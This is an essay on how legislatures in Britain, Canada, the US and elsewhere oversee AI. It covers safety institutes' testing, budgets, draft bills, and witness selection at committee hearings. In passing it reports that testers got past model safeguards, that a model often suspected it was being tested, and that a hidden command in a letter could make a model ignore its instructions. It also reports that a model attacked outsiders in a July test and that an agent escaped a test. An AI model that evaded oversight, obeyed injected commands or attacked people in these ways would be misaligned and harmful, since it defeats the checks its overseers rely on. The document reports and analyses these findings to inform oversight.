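The testers chose to measure how much the model could help with biology research, how well it could hack, how well it could write software, and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. In a typical hacking task, a model gets control of a simulated computer and has to find a piece of text hidden behind a security flaw. Testers repeat such tasks because a model may fail once and succeed the next time. They also give the same tasks to older models, because a success rate of, say, 35% means little by itself. If a model that anyone can already buy scores the same,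 the new one probably adds little danger.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. They called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They had got past most of the safeguards they tested, but neither country's law would have let them delay the release.

Legislators still tend to see results late. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it often suspected it was being tested, but the institute published this finding about three weeks after Anthropic had released the model. A committee drafting a law can easily wait three weeks, but a minister deciding whether to object to a particular release has to rely on a private briefing.

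### What a general test leaves out

An institute measures what a model can do in a laboratory, but a bank or hospital needs to know how well a product built on that model does one job with the organisation's own data and staff. Suppose an institute finds that a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of long documents. If a bank uses it to summarise 1,000 complaints a day and staff read every original, they will catch most of the roughly ten mistakes. If a hospital uses the same model to send 1,000 discharge letters a day and nobody checks them, about ten will contain dangerous mistakes.

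The Epic sepsis model shows how much evaluation depends on local data. Researchers found its faults by running it on one hospital's records, which a safety institute doesn't normally hold. An institute can still tell a health committee about weaknesses that affect every product built on a model. If a hidden command in a patient's letter can make the model ignore its instructions, that matters to every hospital that uses it, and they don't each need to discover it separately.

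This division of work requires institutes and sector regulators to talk to each other, and in Britain the link looks weak. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that the UK institute shares its findings with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other national security organisations, according to Hansard. Her list did not include the FCA or the medicines regulator. But she said the government had given businesses and regulators further guidance on the risks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so some of the institute's findings may reach them indirectly.

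### Six institutes compared

The British and American budgets below come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Some entries for the Asian and Australian institutes are older figures or plans, because current figures are harder to find.

| Institute | Founded | Legal basis | Budget | Staff | Right of access to models | Duty to report to the legislature |
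|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | None; part of the science department | About US$80 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None | None |
| Canadian institute | 2024 | None; part of the industry department | C$50 million at launch, C$50 million more in 2026 | No firm figure | None | None |
| US centre | 2023 | None; part of NIST | US$10 million a year | No firm figure | None | None; a House bill would require a yearly report |
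| South Korea | 2024 | The AI Basic Act lets the science minister run one | No firm figure | About 30 planned at launch | None, though the largest developers must report safety measures to the ministry | None specific to the institute |
| Japan | 2024 | None of its own; part of a government IT agency | No firm figure | About 30 in late 2025, with a plan for about 200 | None | None |
| Australia | 2026 | None; part of the industry department | A$29.9 million announced | No firm figure | None | None |

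Only South Korea mentions its institute in a statute, and that law allows the minister to run one but does not require it. In the other five countries, the government could close its institute without asking the legislature. Legislative committees can still question the responsible ministers and officials, as they can about any department, but they have to know what to ask.

### From "safety" to "security" and "innovation"

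Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president warned against heavy regulation. Judging by the new name, the British government seemed to want to stay close to Washington and to separate catastrophic risks from arguments about fairness.

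The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It still studies loss of control, and its 2026 tests produced some of the best evidence on the subject. The change was a bigger loss for people worried about biased loan decisions, because an institute with more than 100 technical staff no longer covered that problem.

The American change in June 2025 went further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop. He also told it to protect American companies from burdensome regulation by foreign governments. Its findings are therefore awkward for a Canadian or British committee to use, because the body that tests an American model is also supposed to argue against foreign rules for it.

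The US centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September order from President Trump telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Legislators can therefore no longer assume that "superintelligence" in a federal document means what it does in the bills to ban it.

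### A year of silence in Washington

In April 2026 the centre got a new director, whom the administration fired within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director, ABC News reported. By June the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress started asking why.

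That same month the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, in which the centre plays a part. It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to hand over the key ones (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). American legislators and voters therefore can't read the government's test results or its testing rules.

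In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that political staff might alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

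Both could happen. There's no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but nobody outside the government can check while the centre publishes nothing.

### H.R. 9363

The US centre has no statutory basis and exists at the discretion of the executive branch, but a bill in the House of Representatives would change that. The House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The full House does not appear to have voted on it, and if Congress doesn't pass it before January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

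The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to establish the centre within NIST, renamed again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and three months to appoint a director. Members amended this text further before they approved it. The centre would run voluntary tests, some of them classified, with developers and assess models from rival countries. This section of the bill would expire after five years.

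The bill authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money but doesn't provide any, and for 2026 Congress appropriated only up to $10 million. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 "critical technical experts" at the centre, whom the secretary could pay more than normal government rates. A leading AI company can employ far more than 15 specialists on safety alone.

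A statute like this would have prevented little of the trouble in 2026. It gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director "may" publish an assessment, so the centre could legally publish nothing. White House officials could still pressure the staff.

One committee in each chamber of Congress would receive a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals, staffing gaps and any new AI abilities that affect national security. The report would come only after the president's annual budget, whereas the director could send assessments to the National Security Council at any time. A committee that wanted a warning about a particular model would still have to ask for one.

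The bill would also do little for sector regulators. It requires the director to consult the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office, but the FDA and the banking supervisors only if the director considers them relevant. Neither the federal government nor any state could use information a company shared with the centre to regulate that company's related activities. If testers learned from a developer's records that its model gave dangerous medical advice, the FDA would apparently have to establish this from other evidence before acting against the developer.

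Other proposals would go further. H.R. 8516, in the version on the legislative website Bill Sponsor, lists "safety" among the centre's purposes, while the substitute for H.R. 9363 frames risks as matters of national and economic security. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise five times as much money a year and have the centre certify the private auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those auditors would have a legal right of access to the labs, but the government's own testers would still need the labs' permission.

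### Did Canada double its institute's budget?

On 15 June, AI minister Evan Solomon told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology three times that the government had doubled the Canadian institute's budget. Raquel Dancho replied that the institute was getting $50 million out of a $2.3 billion strategy, and that its work was not cyber-defence.

Solomon's claim is correct if he meant the total. In February, Mark Schaan, an official from the industry department, told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that the institute started in 2024 with an initial $50 million. Another $50 million brings the total to $100 million.

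The new money may not double what the institute can spend each year. The original funding was about $10 million a year for five years. If the new money also lasts five years, the institute will have about $20 million a year while the two overlap, still less than a fifth of the British institute's budget. If the new money mainly extends the institute's life, its annual budget may barely rise. Nobody at the hearing asked how long the new money would last, and Solomon did not say.

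Dancho's arithmetic is right too, since $50 million is 2.2% of $2.3 billion. She was also largely right about cyber-defence, although Schaan's list of the institute's research subjects did include the cyber capabilities of advanced AI, alongside deepfakes, malicious uses and alignment. The institute's findings could therefore help people who defend a power grid. But a minister can truthfully say that the safety budget has doubled even if the utilities' defences haven't changed.

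The institute has also taken on work that has little to do with testing frontier models. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Solomon demanded that OpenAI work with the institute to review other past incidents and check whether the company had alerted the police when it should have. He also told MPs he would consult the institute about which AI tool to offer every post-secondary student. These are sensible uses of public experts, but they leave a small institute with fewer people to test whether a new model can hack a power station.

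### Should a developer be able to refuse?

The House Science Committee presents voluntary access as a strength. In its summary of H.R. 9363, the committee says the bill preserves NIST's "nonregulatory role" and strengthens collaboration with industry. The reasoning is that a company will tell a tester more if the tester can't punish it. Testers need unusual things, such as a model without its safeguards or an explanation of how those safeguards work, and a company that expected a fine might have its lawyers deal with the testers instead of its engineers.

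The British record supports this argument. Baroness Lloyd said the UK institute had tested over 30 models and that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Harper, whose party set the institute up, called it "the thing that we are doing well" and repeated an adviser's judgment that it was world-leading. Lloyd agreed with him and other peers who had mentioned the institute, and promised funding through the spending review. The changed safeguards matter most here because they suggest that a body with no power over companies can still influence them. But Lloyd gave no example, so peers could not judge how large the changes were. The debate took place a month before the July test in which a model under the institute's control attacked outsiders.

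Voluntary testing has a selection problem because developers of dangerous models can decline to take part, and the number of models tested doesn't show whether they did. If two of ten developers have built something dangerous and both decline, the institute will test the other eight models, find nothing alarming and report accurately that every model it examined was acceptable. A developer can also take part but provide its model only a few days before release, which leaves too little time to find much.

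Politics can also end a voluntary system. In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor them, ABC News reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose. That claim overlooks the British institute, but it has been closer to the truth in the United States since the centre stopped publishing.

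Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, demand access to it, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it's too early to tell whether the Commission will learn more through compulsion than Britain does from companies that cooperate voluntarily.

Air crash investigation suggests that legislators can give an AI institute the power to demand information without discouraging developers from being candid. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony, but it doesn't regulate airlines or fine them, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The transport department has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. An AI institute with similar powers could insist on seeing a model while assuring the developer that its findings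 would not lead directly to a fine. The analogy is limited because crash investigators usually start work after an accident, whereas an AI institute hopes to examine models before one happens.

The Associated Press's comparison with car testing is less helpful, because federal testers can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without asking the manufacturer. An AI institute can pay to use a model once it is on sale, but it cannot buy access before release or with the safeguards off, when testing is most useful.

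Compulsory access would still not let institutes stop a release, which worries people who want binding limits on frontier models. But an institute that could block a product would need lawyers and an appeals process, and developers would have a strong reason to dispute every result. It seems better for an institute to find the facts and a regulator or minister to act on them, as long as somebody has the power to act. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that nobody in Britain has that power.

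A right of access would be most useful in a country where developers work or whose institute has enough staff to use it. Even with a statutory right, the Canadian institute could still lack the staff to test every important model, most of which come from California. It might gain more from British test results. H.R. 9363 would let the US centre share information with similar bodies in friendly countries, although a developer could still keep its own data from becoming public.

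### Legislators' use of the findings

No law clearly rests on an institute's findings. The nearest case in Britain is probably Kanishka Narayan's September statement to the Commons, which drew partly on incidents the UK institute had reported. The government did not introduce a bill to address them.

Solomon told Canadian MPs that the country's institute was still assessing OpenAI's past incidents, and that "in the meantime" the government had tabled its social media bill, which covers chatbots. The government may have been right not to wait, since children were already using chatbots, but the bill's chatbot duties can't be based on an unfinished assessment.

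Institutes have so far had more visible influence on developers than on legislatures. One reason may be that a test covers a single model, which its developer will replace within months, while a statute may last for decades. A developer can fix a weak safeguard the week it hears about it, but a legislator needs to know whether safeguards in general are getting stronger. That is hard to tell from separate reports on different models tested with different tasks.

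Safety institutes could help legislators by repeating the same tests on each generation of models. The UK institute already does something like this in its work on monitoring. It has found that monitoring is getting harder, and a committee considering whether to require companies to monitor their AI agents could use that finding to judge how long the requirement would keep working.

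## Who testifies, and how committees test what they say

Legislators learn much of what they know about AI from the people they invite to speak. On Canadian committees, each party usually sends the clerk a list of witnesses it wants, so a party that wants an argument in the final report can propose someone who will make it. Anyone else can send a written brief, but members don't get to question its author.

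### Counting the witnesses

The table counts each organisation once, by its main business, and each academic or independent researcher once, by their job at the time.

| Type of witness | Canadian industry study | Treasury Committee, three of its four oral sessions | UK business committee, 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry bodies | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Law firms | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Academics | 9 | 3 | 0 |
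| Non-profits and independent researchers | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Unions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministers, officials and regulators | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 11 |

The Canadian figures come from the committee's transcripts and from witness lists such as myparliament.ca's *Industry and Technology Meeting #27* (2026) and AI Governance Tracker's *INDU Meeting 38*. The figures omit some witnesses, mainly from the hearings on 30 April, 28 May and 16 June, so they are more reliable for the general mix than for exact shares. Two of the eight industry witnesses run federally supported bodies that help fund AI projects, and others might class these bodies as non-profits.

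Most of the Canadian witnesses came from academia and industry, in about equal numbers. One delegation, from an alliance of three telecommunications unions, represented workers, though several witnesses predicted heavy job losses. The count includes no consumer or patient group.

The order of the hearings mattered too. At least nine of the March witnesses were academics, who mostly discussed regulation. The witnesses on 7 May came from three companies, a trade association, a law firm and a non-profit, and much of that hearing was about adoption. Michael Geist explained in March that American law can reach data stored in Canada. Oracle's vice-president described the company's Canadian data centres to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology six weeks later, in May, so any member who wanted to question him about Geist's argument had to recall it from March.

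The Treasury Committee also heard one group at a time. It questioned three trade bodies first, three professors seven weeks later and the regulators in October. No consumer group spoke at those three sessions, although the MPs came to have considerable concerns about harm to consumers. Consumer groups could still submit written evidence.

By contrast, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists critics, AI companies and officials as witnesses an hour apart on one afternoon. Three weeks earlier, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the committee published its invitations and some likely questions, including whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour by their models. Advance notice lets companies rehearse their answers, but also makes it harder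 for them to say they need time to look into the matter.

This format is particularly useful for hearsay, which a committee can admit more freely than a court. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* that a former OpenAI researcher told the MPs about an Anthropic employee who had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa appeared before the same MPs later that afternoon, so they could ask him about it. OpenAI and Meta also sent policy executives. Such executives can say which laws their company would accept, but they may know less than an engineer about why an agent escaped a test.

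### What researchers have found about hearings and lobbying

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped their statements into themes. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve American values.

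Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of 16 in that group. But her table lists 17 people for the first five hearings. She lists eight under the technology industry alone and two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, under both industry and academia. The industry's share was therefore between 47% and 59%, depending on how those two are classified. The last hearing was for insiders' perspectives, and its four witnesses are harder to classify.

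Counting the industry as one bloc also hides disagreements within it. Three of the eight came from companies working on deepfakes. These companies could sell more detection software if Congress restricted deepfakes. OpenAI and Microsoft had quite different interests from theirs.

Her most useful finding is that senators sometimes dropped the caveats witnesses had attached to their claims. Sam Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". However, he also said that senators hadn't talked about those uses much, which is some evidence against the view that promises dominated the hearings.

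Leach gives representative examples of each theme without saying how often it came up, and she has no comparison group of hearings with fewer company witnesses. Her study therefore can't establish that the choice of witnesses changed what senators believed. When Blumenthal said that a pause in AI development wasn't going to happen, Leach took it as acceptance of the industry's story that AI is inevitable, but he may only have meant that a pause didn't have enough votes to pass.

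Most lobbying happens outside hearings. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 the year before. The count includes every organisation that reported lobbying on AI, whatever it asked for. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence government. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and ten described them shaping academic research, for example by funding it. These are perceptions from a small group, but if they are right, inviting more professors to testify would only partly balance a witness list.

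### A good question and a missed one

With three witnesses in an hour, opening statements take up to 15 minutes, which leaves time for at most seven turns of six minutes. A member can still test a witness's claim in one turn. On 26 January 2026, Pina D'Agostino, a law professor at York University in Toronto, told the Standing Committee on Science and Research that data created and stored on Canadian soil needs to stay in Canada. MP Vincent Ho asked her whether the US CLOUD Act could reach data held in Canada by an American company such as CoreWeave. "With the way it's configured now, it can be," she said, and called for stronger protections.

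The committee had heard that location was what mattered. Within a couple of minutes, Ho showed that location wasn't enough by asking D'Agostino a narrow factual question to which he already knew the answer. He had told the committee that he was once a fellow at the legal clinic she founded, but he pressed her anyway.

Ho did not correct D'Agostino's statement that Canada was not yet a signatory to the CLOUD Act and was still negotiating. The act binds American providers whatever Canada signs, and the negotiations concern a separate agreement between the two countries. Ho then spent much of his remaining time criticising the government over its funding of Cohere. When he finally asked which gaps in Canadian law Parliament should fill, probably the question a legislature most needed answered, the chair told him his time was up.

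On 7 May, Michael Guglielmin asked Kulbir Colin Singh Dhillon of the Centre for Designing Change whether AI would create jobs or cause mass unemployment. Dhillon told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that companies would cut staff if they could, and gave an example: "I think, Meta announced 16,000 layoffs" that Monday. Guglielmin moved on to humanoid robots without asking whether the number was right or how many of those jobs AI had replaced. The next MP returned to jobs, but asked a different witness what the government should do about them.

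A figure that a witness half-remembered is now in the official transcript, where a later speaker can quote it as evidence given to Parliament. A follow-up question would have helped, but MPs have little reason to use their six minutes to check a number, especially one that supports their argument.

Giving each questioner more time would help more than holding longer hearings. US House committees may let staff question a witness for up to half an hour for each party, which is long enough to trace a claim to its source. Committees can also avoid the time limits of a hearing by writing letters. A minister can evade a question in a letter too, but the chair has time to notice and ask again. The UK Treasury Committee wrote to the Economic Secretary on 20 October 2025 and received a reply dated 29 October, then wrote again on 4 November and received a reply dated 13 November.

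### Interests that members may not hear about

Witnesses usually name their employer, and some also mention other affiliations. Colin Bennett told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he advised civil liberties and digital rights groups, and Bengio mentioned his non-profit, LawZero. Dhillon mentioned his own start-up only in passing, after his opening statement, and in the next sentence said that every start-up needs customers and capital.

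Carole Piovesan first disclosed that her law firm advises clients on AI risk. She then proposed a Canadian "AI assurance market", in which accredited auditors and laboratories would test AI before and after organisations put it to important uses. Government purchasers would demand the results, and insurers would consider them. Firms like hers could gain business from this, but the proposal is still serious because a rule does little if nobody checks whether an AI system meets it. Her disclosure let members weigh both the proposal's merits and her firm's interest in it.

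An academic witness's title may or may not reveal a connection to a company. Neil Lawrence, who gave evidence to the Treasury Committee, is the DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge, a post created with a gift from DeepMind, Google's AI company. A committee member might reasonably ask about the gift before relying on his view of Google, though it doesn't make him DeepMind's spokesman.

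People also move between government, Parliament and the companies. Anthropic's witness on 13 October, Lord Booth-Smith, sits in the House of Lords and was chief of staff to the former prime minister Rishi Sunak. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted what she called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts were too big to manage by having him sit out particular decisions.

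The US House of Representatives already requires witnesses from outside government to list related federal grants and contracts and payments from foreign governments. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The rule has a large gap for AI, since a professor whose laboratory depends on company funding may have nothing to declare. A better form would ask about employers, clients, research funding and shareholdings in AI over the past three years. The clerk could publish it with the transcript, so that disclosure would take none of the witness's five minutes of testimony.

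### The dispute over Canada's consultation

Consultations can reach people whom committees never invite, but someone has to summarise their answers. In October 2025 the Canadian government held a 30-day "sprint" to collect views for its AI strategy and received about 10,000 responses. Officials used AI to analyse them and published "What We Heard" reports.

Geist, who read the underlying material, told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the reports felt more like "what we want you to think we heard" and that their emphasis didn't reflect the main concerns of the experts or the public. He accepted that the issues in the reports were important. He also gave the government credit for releasing the experts' submissions and the raw responses, without which nobody outside government could have made his criticism.

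The AI may have misread responses, or officials may have given it poor categories or chosen which of its results to stress. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist on the minister's AI task force, told the Standing Committee on Science and Research that no theme came up more consistently in his own consultations than public trust. The national strategy treats low trust as an obstacle to adoption, so that message reached ministers, though whether they gave it enough weight is a matter of judgment.

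A committee could check whether the summary was accurate by having two people read the same random sample of 400 responses, without seeing the AI's labels, and record what each response asked for. At three minutes a response, this would take each reader 20 hours. The result would show how common each concern was among all 10,000 responses to within about five percentage points. If 45% of the sample wanted stricter regulation and the official figure was 20%, Geist would be right. Even an accurate summary would describe only the people who chose to respond, who probably care more about AI than most Canadians do.

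A similar dispute arose earlier in Ottawa over the failed AI bill. A defender of the bill told the committee studying it that consultations had included more than 300 stakeholders, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Teresa Scassa complained that the government had held no public consultation before introducing it. Both claims can be true, because meetings with invited organisations are not a public consultation.

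In Australia, The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted a letter from an independent AI inquiry. Canada's release of the raw responses is the better model because critics can compare the summary with them.

### Research staff and scientific advisers

The Library of Parliament's analysts could have checked Dhillon's layoff figure during the hearing. They might list every number a witness gives and ask for a source within a week. The committee could then leave out figures nobody can support.

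Britain's Parliament also has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short, impartial briefings for members of both Houses. The US Congress had a larger body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does some of the same work.

Canada's government has more scientific advice on AI than its Parliament does. In October the prime minister, Mark Carney, chose researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders for a new council to advise ministers (Kervin, 2026, *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI*). Committees often hear from the same people who advise the government. Two of the three professors at the science committee's January hearing, Gupta and Gail Murphy, had served on the minister's task force. Both disclosed this, but they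 are an awkward choice to judge a strategy they helped shape.

A committee could appoint a standing scientific adviser. Before each hearing, the adviser would tell members which of a witness's claims other experts dispute and suggest a question that would expose the disagreement. Members might adopt the adviser's opinions, though, on a subject where well-qualified people differ about timelines by a decade or more. Appointing two advisers who disagree would cost little more and make it easier for members to see when they are relying on one adviser's opinion.

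### Seven studies or one committee

At least seven Canadian parliamentary committees have recently studied AI. Four were House of Commons committees, on industry, ethics, science and heritage. The Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage published its report as *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries* (2026). The other three were Senate committees, on social affairs, transport and communications, and human rights. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* covers the last of these subjects.

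Some witnesses appeared before two committees and had to start again at the second. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié appeared before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in January and the industry committee in March. The minister, Evan Solomon, went to the ethics committee in February and the industry committee in June. Members of one committee could read the other's transcript but had no duty to take up its unanswered questions.

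Committees also have to fit AI around their other work. John Brassard, who chairs the ethics committee, blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for delays to its AI work, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The industry committee spent the last few minutes of its first AI hearing on a report about the defence industry.

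Those are good reasons for a standing AI committee, an idea that interests MPs from several parties, as Legree reported on 1 December. Its members would hear the same claims often enough to recognise a weak one, and could call a company back a year later to ask whether it had kept its promises. The British business committee has tried to get some of this benefit by keeping its AI inquiry open and returning to unresolved questions.

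Australia has tried something close to the Canadian proposal. Its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence heard from industry, unions, researchers and ordinary Australians, and in November made more than 40 recommendations, ranging from copyright payments to a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Small businesses got only a brief mention. A committee that covers so much has less time for each industry, and a temporary one can't press the government for a response after it disbands.

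With an AI committee, Canada could lose knowledge of particular sectors. When the Treasury Committee questioned regulators about trading models, one of its MPs had audited mortgage-based securities just before the financial crisis. An AI committee might have nobody with that kind of experience in banking, let alone in hospitals and power grids. It would also give technology companies a single small group of MPs to win over. The Senate hearings that Leach studied took place in a specialised technology subcommittee, and about half of the witnesses at the first five still came from the industry.

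An AI committee's expertise is most useful on frontier models, which don't clearly fall to any sector committee, and on general questions such as whether safety tests still work. It is less useful on loan scoring or medical devices, where members need to know the industry. A legislature can add such a committee without taking the subject away from the others, as Britain did with its Environmental Audit Committee, which examines environmental policy across all departments. A Canadian version could include one member each from the industry, health, finance and defence committees. These members would have less time for their other work, but they could use what they learned in it.
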